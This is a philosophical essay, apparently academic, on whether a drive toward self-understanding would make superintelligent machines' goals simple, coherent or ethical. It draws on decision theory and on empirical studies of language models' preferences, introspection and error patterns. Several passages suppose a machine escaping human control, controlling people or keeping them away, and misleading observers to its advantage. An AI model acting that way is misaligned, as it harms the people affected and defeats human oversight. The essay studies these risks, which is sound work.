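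The aim of self-understanding would make more difference if the machine were wrong about itself. Suppose a machine has learned to collect points by moving in circles, but thinks of itself as trying to win races. If it wanted to make sense of its behaviour, the circles would puzzle it. It could resolve the puzzle either by no longer circling or by concluding that it is a point collector and carrying on.

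Designers might try to exploit this by telling a machine that it is kind, as experimenters told children that they were tidy. If the machine believed them and had a strong enough drive to live up to its self-conception, it might behave more kindly. But a machine that wanted an accurate picture of itself would also have a motive to check the claim, and if it found that its other motives were not kind at all, it might stop believing the designers. The method would probably work best on a machine whose motives were already partly kind.

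### Would it think again about its goal?

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, doubt that a superintelligence would keep pursuing a foolish goal without reflecting on it. They distinguish instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given goal, from general intelligence, which includes the ability to step back from a task and ask what matters. For example, an adult playing chess with a young child may decide that the point is for both of them to enjoy it, and let the child win.

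Müller and Cannon argue that the usual case for thinking that AI might destroy humanity confuses instrumental intelligence with general intelligence. They say the orthogonality thesis holds for instrumental intelligence, but a machine would need general intelligence to escape human control. They imagine a vastly improved version of AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go. Those who fear such a machine suppose it could think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off." Müller and Cannon ask why it couldn't also think that some things are more important than winning at Go.

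Dung replies that it probably could think so, but might have no motive to act on the thought. A machine that wants only paperclips will see that changing its goal would mean fewer paperclips. It may be able to reconsider the goal, and even write excellent papers on ethics, without caring what it morally ought to do.

People do change their final ends, as Müller and Cannon stress, so Dung has to explain why machines would be different. He suggests that a machine's final goal may be more like the human drives for food and oxygen, which nobody gives up through reasoning. He also suggests that training may fix a machine's goals independently of its reasoning, which has no parallel in people. The second suggestion has more evidence, from the systems that competently pursue pointless scores, though Dung notes that it may not apply to machines trained in other ways.

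Velleman's aim would fill part of the gap that Dung describes. A machine that wanted to understand itself would have a motive to examine its goal, even if doing so produced no paperclips. But it would examine the goal in order to explain its behaviour, and because the goal explains that behaviour very well, the machine would most likely have no motive to change it.

Müller and Cannon list thoughts that defenders of the usual argument must suppose their game-playing machine could not have, including that consistent goals are better than inconsistent ones, and that stabbing a human hurts them and is therefore something to avoid. The drive toward self-understanding would give the machine an interest in the first thought, since conflicting goals make behaviour harder to explain, but not in the second unless it already cared about people.

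Bostrom allows that an agent may change its final goals if it has preferences about what its goals should be. A drive toward self-understanding is a little like such a preference. If a machine wanted both to make paperclips and to protect people, and could not explain its behaviour while it had both goals, the drive might lead it to give one up, and we could not safely assume that it would give up making paperclips.

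### A machine without the aim

A paperclip maximiser might not want to understand itself. It would then not be an agent by Velleman's definition. Its factory-building would be goal-directed activity, like a hand shooting out to catch a falling glass, but it would have no reasons for what it did.

Velleman's theory therefore offers little reassurance about such a machine. If the machine has the aim, it can keep nearly any coherent goal, and if it lacks the aim, the standard of intelligibility doesn't apply to it, but it can still turn the world into paperclips. Bostrom anticipates the second case, allowing that a highly intelligent system might be too alien to have anything like beliefs and desires. He warns that systems can be very powerful even if they fail to meet philosophers' standards of rationality.

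Dung makes a parallel point about morality. Some philosophers hold that anyone who sincerely judges an act wrong must have some motivation not to do it. Dung argues that this doesn't show that a superintelligence, which would know the moral truth, would have to behave well, because these philosophers are only saying what counts as a sincere moral judgement. If a machine says that killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips, they will say that it didn't really make the judgement. "This is not comforting," Dung writes, and it is no more comforting to say that the machine isn't really an agent.

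Others would call it an agent anyway. Chai and Railton's working paper *Agency in Humans and AI* (2025, updated July 2026) describes agency as a set of seven capacities that come in degrees: representing the environment and oneself, having goals, forming expectations about the value of different behaviours, making decisions, planning and monitoring one's progress, learning from feedback, and doing all this without outside control. A sponge larva looking for a place to settle on a reef and a robot vacuum cleaner each have a few of these to a small degree.

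A machine could have all seven features on Chai and Railton's list to a high degree without wanting to make sense of itself. They mention self-reflection only among the further capacities of more sophisticated agents, and even self-reflection need not involve a wish to act intelligibly. Velleman could say that they are describing activity and calling it "agency". That dispute is partly about a word. But Chai and Railton's list is more useful to anyone worried about what machines might do, because a machine with goals, plans and independence can do great harm whether or not it understands itself.

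The dilemma does not refute Velleman, who was trying to explain human action and never offered his theory as a protection against machines. But it shows that little follows from calling something an agent in his sense. On his view, an agent that killed people for paperclips might be making no mistake. A philosopher who thinks that agency commits everyone to morality would face only half the dilemma, because a machine that met her definition of an agent would at least be making a mistake if it did this.

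Elijah Millgram, whose argument Walden discusses, would say that we should instead ask which ways of organising action are worth designing. He compares theories of action with styles of computer programming. Programmers invent styles to solve problems, so nobody argues about which style is necessary to being a program. His advice is hard for human beings to follow, since they can't easily redesign themselves, but it suits machines well. On his approach, we should ask whether it would be a good idea to build a machine that wants to understand itself.

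### What the aim would add

Any capable machine would need some knowledge of itself. Chai and Railton cite a principle from control theory that a system regulates a process well only if it has a model of that process and of its own power to affect it. They think that neural networks, which underlie most current AI, could in principle acquire models of themselves. Even a paperclip maximiser would therefore want an accurate self-model, as a means to making more paperclips.

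Velleman's aim would make the machine value self-understanding even when it didn't serve the machine's other goals. It might pause before a useful step that it couldn't explain, or investigate a puzzling habit that did no harm. How much this mattered would depend on the strength of the drive. If the machine wanted paperclips very badly, a weak drive toward self-understanding would affect its choice only when the options would yield about the same number of paperclips.

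The aim might also arise without anyone designing it. Velleman thinks that in humans it is a by-product of curiosity and self-awareness. A machine that was curious about everything and could represent itself might come to want to understand its own behaviour. But if it explored the world only because exploring helped it make paperclips, it would probably want to understand itself only as far as that helped it make paperclips.

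It is less clear whom such a machine would be trying to understand. Chai and Railton regard the unity of the self in AI agents as an unsolved problem. Bostrom points out that software agents might copy themselves, swap memories and change their personalities, and suggests that it may be better to tell them apart by their final goals. If a machine came to think of itself as whatever carries on making paperclips, then giving up paperclips would be the most out-of-character thing it could do, and the aim of self-understanding would protect that goal.

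A machine with this aim might care about its surroundings as well. People lose track of what they are doing when others keep interrupting them, and a machine might likewise want to live among things and people that don't upset its expectations. It could achieve this by being honest with people and learning what they want, which is what Velleman hopes human beings will do. It could also do so by controlling people or keeping them away from its factories. A machine far more powerful than us might find control easier, and the aim itself would give it no reason to avoid control.

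### Intelligible to whom?

We might not understand even a machine that understood itself perfectly. The aim Velleman describes is for an agent to be able to explain what it does, and a machine could explain its behaviour to itself in terms that no human would recognise.

Chai and Railton note that people understand each other partly because they have similar bodies and grew up in similar ways. We can often work out what someone wants by imagining ourselves in their place. This is much less reliable with a machine that has neither a human body nor a human history. They add that nobody's mind is fully transparent, even to its owner, and that researchers can probe the inside of a neural network in ways they can't probe another person. The difficulty may therefore not be permanent, but they think that for now we understand AI agents much less well than we understand other people.

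Walden's own theory might seem to guarantee that we could understand any agent, because he argues that nobody can have an intention unless others could interpret her as having it. In his example, Nigel plants bombs around Windsor Castle. He might intend to blow the castle up, or he might be a guerrilla artist whose bombs contain only paint. Walden claims that an interpreter must in principle be able to discover what makes Nigel's intention one or the other. If he is right, a machine could not have an intention to make paperclips that was hidden from every possible observer.

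But Walden's interpreter knows everything that anyone could learn by observing Nigel. Real observers know far less, and a machine cleverer than they are could mislead them if it saw an advantage in doing so. Understanding the machine would not make it harmless either, since we might correctly interpret it as wanting to turn us into paperclips.

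## Would such a machine prefer simple, coherent and predictable goals?

A machine that wanted to understand itself could keep almost any final goal, but it might still prefer some kinds of goal to others. Simple goals, coherent goals and goals that lead to predictable behaviour all sound easier to understand, but a goal can have one of these properties without having all three. A chess program has the simple goal of checkmate, yet its own programmers can rarely predict its next move. A clerk who follows three hundred regulations to the letter has complicated aims but behaves very predictably.

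### Preferences that go round in a circle

Velleman's essay "The Story of Rational Action" connects coherence with self-understanding. It discusses decision theory, the mathematical study of choice, which sets axioms for preferences. In his 2004 replies, Velleman summarizes his argument that these axioms are norms of rationality because anyone whose preferences satisfy them can describe those preferences "in integrative terms", and so gains the kind of self-knowledge that reasons usually provide.

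Buchak's *Decision Theory* explains that philosophers came to the subject with two questions: how one ought to act, and what action reveals about the actor's mind. Velleman in effect uses the second question to answer the first, holding that people ought to have preferences that let them work out what they themselves want.

Two axioms concern choices without risk. Preferences are complete if, for any two outcomes, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent. They are transitive if an agent who prefers *x* to *y* and *y* to *z* also prefers *x* to *z*. Given a finite list of outcomes and both axioms, we can assign each outcome a number, its utility, so that the agent always prefers the outcome with the higher number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* stresses that utility here means value according to the agent.

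Suppose a woman is choosing between flats and always prefers whichever of two is better on at least two of three counts:

| | Rent | Light | Distance from work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat A | Best | Worst | Middle |
| Flat B | Middle | Best | Worst |
| Flat C | Worst | Middle | Best |

She prefers flat A to flat B, B to C, and C to A. No set of utilities can represent these preferences, because A's utility would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's. If she lives in A and will pay $50 to move to any flat she likes better, she moves to C, then to B, then back to A, and has spent $150. She might well wonder what she is doing. Velleman's theory explains her puzzlement, since she has no motive for paying to end up where she started.

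Yet each move made sense to her, and she can state the rule behind all of them in one sentence. Velleman's argument shows that obeying the axioms is one way to have preferences that one can sum up, but not that it is the only way. He could object that her rule gives no answer when all three flats are on offer. That is a real defect, but she could repair it by taking the cheapest in such cases, and her preferences would still be circular whenever she compared two flats at a time.

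Obeying these axioms doesn't guarantee understanding either. Someone could rank five hundred outcomes in random order and have no circular preferences. She could assign each outcome a utility and use the numbers to predict her choices, but they would only reflect her ranking, so she still couldn't say why she put a pet parrot above a trip to Rome.

### The Allais choices

A further axiom, independence, concerns risk. It requires that if two gambles have the same result in some circumstances, that shared result should make no difference to which gamble one prefers. The French economist Maurice Allais devised a famous pair of choices that puts it under strain. Imagine a draw from a hundred numbered tickets, with these prizes:

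| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Gamble 1B | Nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| Gamble 2A | $1 million | $1 million | Nothing |
| Gamble 2B | Nothing | $5 million | Nothing |

Many people prefer 1A to 1B and 2B to 2A. But 1A and 1B differ only on the first eleven tickets, and on those tickets they are identical to 2A and 2B. Let *u*(1) and *u*(5) be the utilities of the two prizes, and let the utility of nothing be 0. Preferring 1A means that

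*u*(1) > 0.89*u*(1) + 0.10*u*(5), so 0.11*u*(1) > 0.10*u*(5).

Preferring 2B means that 0.10*u*(5) > 0.11*u*(1). Nobody's utilities can satisfy both.

Someone who makes these choices may have a good explanation for them. If she took 1B and won nothing, she would know that she had thrown away a certain million. If she took 2B and learned only that she had lost, she would have little reason to blame herself, because 2A would have won on only one of the ninety losing tickets. She fears that kind of regret, knows that she fears it, and chooses accordingly, so she does not seem to lack self-understanding.

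A defender of the axioms can say that she never broke them, because winning nothing after refusing a sure million is worse than simply winning nothing. If, for example, the utilities are 1 for a million, 1.2 for five million, 0 for simply winning nothing and −2 for winning nothing after refusing the million, then 1A scores 1 and 1B scores 0.99, while 2A scores 0.11 and 2B scores 0.12, which fits her choices. But if we may redescribe outcomes whenever we like, any choices can satisfy the axioms. We could defend the woman with the flats too, by treating "A when I could have had B" as a different outcome from "A when I could have had C".

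The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez raises three questions about decision theory, including how finely to distinguish outcomes. According to *Decision Theory and Rationality* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he concludes that no set of answers lets the theory guide, assess and explain choices all at once. Velleman's account is vulnerable to this conclusion because he wants the axioms to assess preferences *by* making them explicable.

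Velleman's best option would be to allow a new description only when it mentions something that actually moves the agent. This would allow fear of regret but exclude a distinction invented to save the theory. But it would also make intelligibility the real standard, with the axioms as a fairly good guide to it. A machine with Velleman's aim would want preferences it could explain. It might also make its preferences coherent to avoid losing resources on useless swaps, but any machine that wanted to keep its resources would do that, whether or not it wanted to understand itself.

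### Simpler goals or a better self-model

A woman who teaches, sings in a choir and looks after her father may not know from one day to the next how she will spend her evenings. She could simplify her life by giving up the choir, or she could leave it as complicated as it is and keep a better diary so that she knows more about it.

The same choice comes up in an identity crisis, which Velleman describes in *Self to Self* as the disintegration of a self-image that has come into conflict with itself or with the person's experience. The person may feel that he no longer knows who he is, though nobody doubts that he is the same man. Because the problem is in his self-image, he can often fix it by making that image more accurate, without changing his aims.

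People sometimes have to simplify their goals because their attention and memory are limited. A superintelligent machine would have far more of both. If it wanted to protect a forest, keep its promises and compose music, it could keep track of all three without much trouble. Dropping the music would mean giving up something it wanted, whereas improving its self-model would take only computing time. The drive toward self-understanding would therefore usually lead it to improve the model rather than simplify its goals.

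Velleman's agent needs to know only what it is doing and which motives explain it, and a richer set of motives adds little to that task. A more intelligent machine is harder to model, so its self-knowledge might never catch up, which would matter if it needed a complete model of its own workings. The pressure to simplify would be strongest on a machine with little computing power to spare, or on one that wanted hardly anything except to understand itself, the only kind of agent seriously tempted by the dark room.

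### Why a machine can't look up its own decision

Greater intelligence doesn't help as much with predictability. Suppose a machine takes a thousand steps to reach a decision, and tries to predict the result by simulating the whole process. If the simulation is part of the process, it has to include a simulation of itself, which has to include another, and so on. If it is separate, it will in general take about as long as deciding would, and by the time it finishes, the machine has worked out what to do. Shortcuts exist in easy cases, such as when a machine that always buys the cheapest steel predicts its order from a price list, but no shortcut works for every decision.

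A prediction can also change the decision. Let *p* be the action that the machine predicts, and let *f*(*p*) be what it would do after making that prediction. The prediction is correct only if *f*(*p*) = *p*. A machine that always turned the opposite way from the one it predicted could never predict its turn correctly, however clever it was. The woman choosing her lunch would be right whether she predicted soup or a sandwich, because she would then choose what she had predicted.

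Velleman's mechanism avoids the difficulty because a drive toward self-understanding pushes *f*(*p*) toward *p*. The machine could therefore know its next step without simulating itself.

This mechanism works only for what the machine can bring about and is about to do. The machine can't settle today how it will respond next year to facts it hasn't yet learned. It also can't work out everything a much cleverer successor would decide, because then it would already be as clever as that successor. Since the mechanism works equally well for a machine that makes paperclips and one that nurses the sick, a wish for predictability gives the machine almost no reason to prefer one goal to the other. That wish would, however, count against a goal like defying all forecasts, including the machine's own.

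### Petersen's argument from coherence to ethics

Even if none of this does much to narrow down a machine's goals, coherence might still do so while the machine is learning what its goals are. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, argues that even the goal of maximising paperclips is too complicated for anyone to program in advance. The machine will have to learn whether staples count, and whether paperclips count if they are 20 nanometres long or so flimsy that they snap at a touch. It will also have to learn whether a paperclip still counts if all the paper, and everyone who might have clipped it, has been turned into paperclips.

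The idea that a machine could learn a final goal faces what Petersen calls Hume's dilemma. If the machine corrects the goal by some further standard, that standard was its real final goal all along, and if it has no standard, the change is arbitrary. Petersen replies that people do seem to improve their final ends, as Scrooge does when he comes to care more about warmth and company than money, and that they do it by making their beliefs and aims cohere. He thinks coherence is substantial enough to guide this reasoning but too formal to be a goal itself.

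He then extends coherence beyond the individual, in roughly these steps:

1. A coherent agent has to cooperate with its future selves.
2. Software can copy, split and rewrite itself, so a machine will see no sharp line between a future self and a descendant that carries on its goals.
3. The same connection runs backward, to the human designers whose goals the machine was meant to carry on. It will therefore specify its goal in a way they could recognise, and make *useful* paperclips.
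4. The designers' goals are connected in turn with those of other people. A machine that tries to make all these goals cohere is doing something very close to ethical reasoning.

For the first step, Petersen borrows Hortense, a character the philosopher Sharon Street describes as at war with herself. Like Parfit's hedonist, Hortense doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. She books a painful operation for a Tuesday to save a little on anaesthetic. But she knows she will be horrified and cancel when the day comes, so she considers hiring thugs to drag her there.

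Hortense shows how coherence can rule out a goal. But Street also invents someone who changes every week so that pain really doesn't bother him on Tuesdays. He can book his operations for Tuesdays without conflict, and Petersen agrees that he is coherent. His preferences are about as strange as Hortense's, so she is incoherent because she plots against herself, not because her preferences are strange.

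The argument is weakest where it moves from blurred boundaries to shared goals. A hill and a valley are different even if there may be no exact point where one becomes the other. A machine might consult its designers' intentions to find out what "paperclip" means without taking on anything else they cared about. It could also make its goals coherent by leaving out other people's, which would be much easier than reconciling everyone's.

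Velleman's aim would strengthen one part of the argument, because a machine that wanted to explain itself would want to know why its designers gave it this goal. It might discover that they wanted to hold papers together. But their purpose would explain the machine's goal whether or not the machine adopted that purpose. People can likewise learn why evolution gave them a taste for sugar without deciding to eat what evolution would have favoured.

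Petersen accepts the philosopher Allan Gibbard's point that a thoroughly coherent Caligula could want as much suffering as possible. He also concedes that his argument doesn't apply to a machine whose goal is simple enough to specify exactly. He puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30%. Four years later, his *Machines learning values* (Petersen 2020) still began from the problem that it is unclear how any system could learn its final values. Coherence can fill in the details of a goal and remove contradictions, such as both requiring and forbidding very small paperclips, but the goal's basic direction has to come from what the machine already wants or from the people whose goals it takes into account.

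### Do language models have coherent preferences?

Experiments on language models, which learn to produce text from enormous amounts of human writing, provide some evidence about how coherence develops. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer and repeated the questions with the options in both orders. The models could answer only "A" or "B".

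They then fitted a statistical model that gives each outcome *x* an average utility μ(*x*) and a variance σ²(*x*). The probability that a language model chooses *x* over *y* is

Φ((μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*))),

where Φ converts a score on the bell curve into a probability. If the averages are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, for example, the model should choose *x* about 84% of the time. This formula described the larger models' choices better than the smaller ones'. Circular preferences also became rarer with size, falling below 1% of sampled triples in the largest models. Coin tosses would produce a circle in a quarter of them.

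Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its possible outcomes. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option that had the highest utility for them more than 60% of the time.

In one respect the larger models may have been less coherent. The experimenters offered models a choice between $1,000 now and other sums after 1 to 60 months, and left out those whose answers gave no consistent pattern. Among the rest, hyperbolic discounting, which is also common in people, fitted better as models got larger. In a typical hyperbolic formula, a sum delayed by *n* months is worth the sum divided by 1 + 0.1*n*. By this formula, $1,500 in six months is worth about $938, so $1,000 now is better. But if we delay both payments by two years, the $1,500 is worth $375 and the $1,000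 only $294. An agent like this plans to wait for the $1,500, then changes its mind when the $1,000 is nearly due. Mazeika and colleagues emphasise instead that hyperbolic discounting gives considerable weight to the distant future.

None of this requires a wish to be coherent. Kitchen scales rank weights without circularity and have no such wish. The models learned from text by people who mostly prefer health to illness and more money to less, and Mazeika and colleagues suspect that shared training data explains why larger models' preferences resemble one another. To find Velleman's drive, an experimenter would have to show that a model changes what it prefers, or holds back from choosing, *because* it can't explain a preference.

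### Errors on long tasks

Short questions may also make models look steadier than they are. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same task many times, usually at least 30, and divided their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

"Error-incoherence" is the share of a model's error that comes from variance rather than bias. It is zero if the model picks the same wrong answer every time, and higher if its wrong answers are scattered. A model can improve and still score worse on this measure. If its error falls from 0.50 to 0.20 while the variance falls only from 0.30 to 0.16, its error-incoherence rises from 60% to 80%.

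The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. Newer models have since overtaken all of these, so the trends are more informative than the scores. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more of their error came from variance. Even among answers to the same question, the half with longer reasoning was clearly more incoherent than the half with shorter reasoning, though about equally accurate.

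Model size had mixed effects. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent ones on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate a procedure that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a function. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, meaning that they learned the correct target sooner than they learned to move toward it consistently.

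These findings are compatible with those of Mazeika and colleagues, who combined many answers to each question, which makes behaviour look more orderly. When Hägele and colleagues averaged groups of *E* answers from o4-mini, the variance fell in proportion to 1/*E* and the bias stayed the same. A model can have a stable ranking on average and still become incoherent in any single long task.

Hägele and colleagues expect failures of advanced AI to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. But they allow that if designers train a system on the wrong objective, the resulting bias could come to dominate as the system gets better at everything else.

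Their measure is weak evidence for or against self-understanding. A model could give thirty different answers and have a clear explanation for each, or give the same wrong answer thirty times without knowing why. The cases where these models lost track of what they were doing suggest that they didn't reliably check. But people lose track too, as Schapiro did when she sat down to grade papers, and Velleman doesn't conclude that they lack the drive to understand themselves.

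### Predicting and justifying themselves

Two other lines of research look closer to Velleman's theory. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Felix Binder and colleagues trained a language model to predict features of its own answers to hypothetical prompts, such as whether it would favour a short-term or a long-term option. They trained a second model to predict the first one's answers from records of its behaviour. The first model predicted itself better than the second model predicted it, which suggested it had information about itself that the records didn't supply. The advantage appeared on simple tasks but not more complex ones.

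Later work has been less encouraging. In 2025 Siyuan Song, Jennifer Hu and Kyle Mahowald asked models about grammar and likely next words. They found no evidence that a model's reports matched its own internal probabilities any better than they matched those of a very similar model.

A model could predict itself perfectly and still lack Velleman's drive. Binder and his colleagues trained their models to make accurate predictions, so the skill doesn't show that a model would seek self-knowledge without that training. They also tested whether the models' predictions matched their behaviour, whereas Velleman's drive would lead a model to change its behaviour to match its predictions.

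Steven Lehr, Mahzarin Banaji and colleagues found a change of that general kind in 2025. They had GPT-4o write an essay for or against Vladimir Putin and then asked it to evaluate him. Its evaluations shifted toward the side it had just defended, and more so when the prompt appeared to let it choose which essay to write. Dissonance theory predicts that choice has this effect in people, though Vaidis and colleagues failed to find it.

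The model may have been reproducing the pattern from its training, since decades of writing about dissonance describe it. A simpler explanation is that the essay was still part of the text GPT-4o was continuing, and a favourable rating is a likely continuation of a favourable essay, especially one whose writer seems to have chosen the topic. Consistency with earlier text could produce the result even if the model had no wish to explain why it wrote the essay.

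A better experiment would adapt for models the test in which people acquire a habit they can predict but not explain. Researchers could train a model always to choose the third item on a list, explain the habit to some copies but not to others, and see whether the uninformed copies tended to drop it without being rewarded for doing so. If they did, that would be some evidence for the drive. But a model trained on many descriptions of puzzled people might hesitate at the third item only because it was imitating them, so the researchers would also have to look inside the network for the cause of the hesitation.
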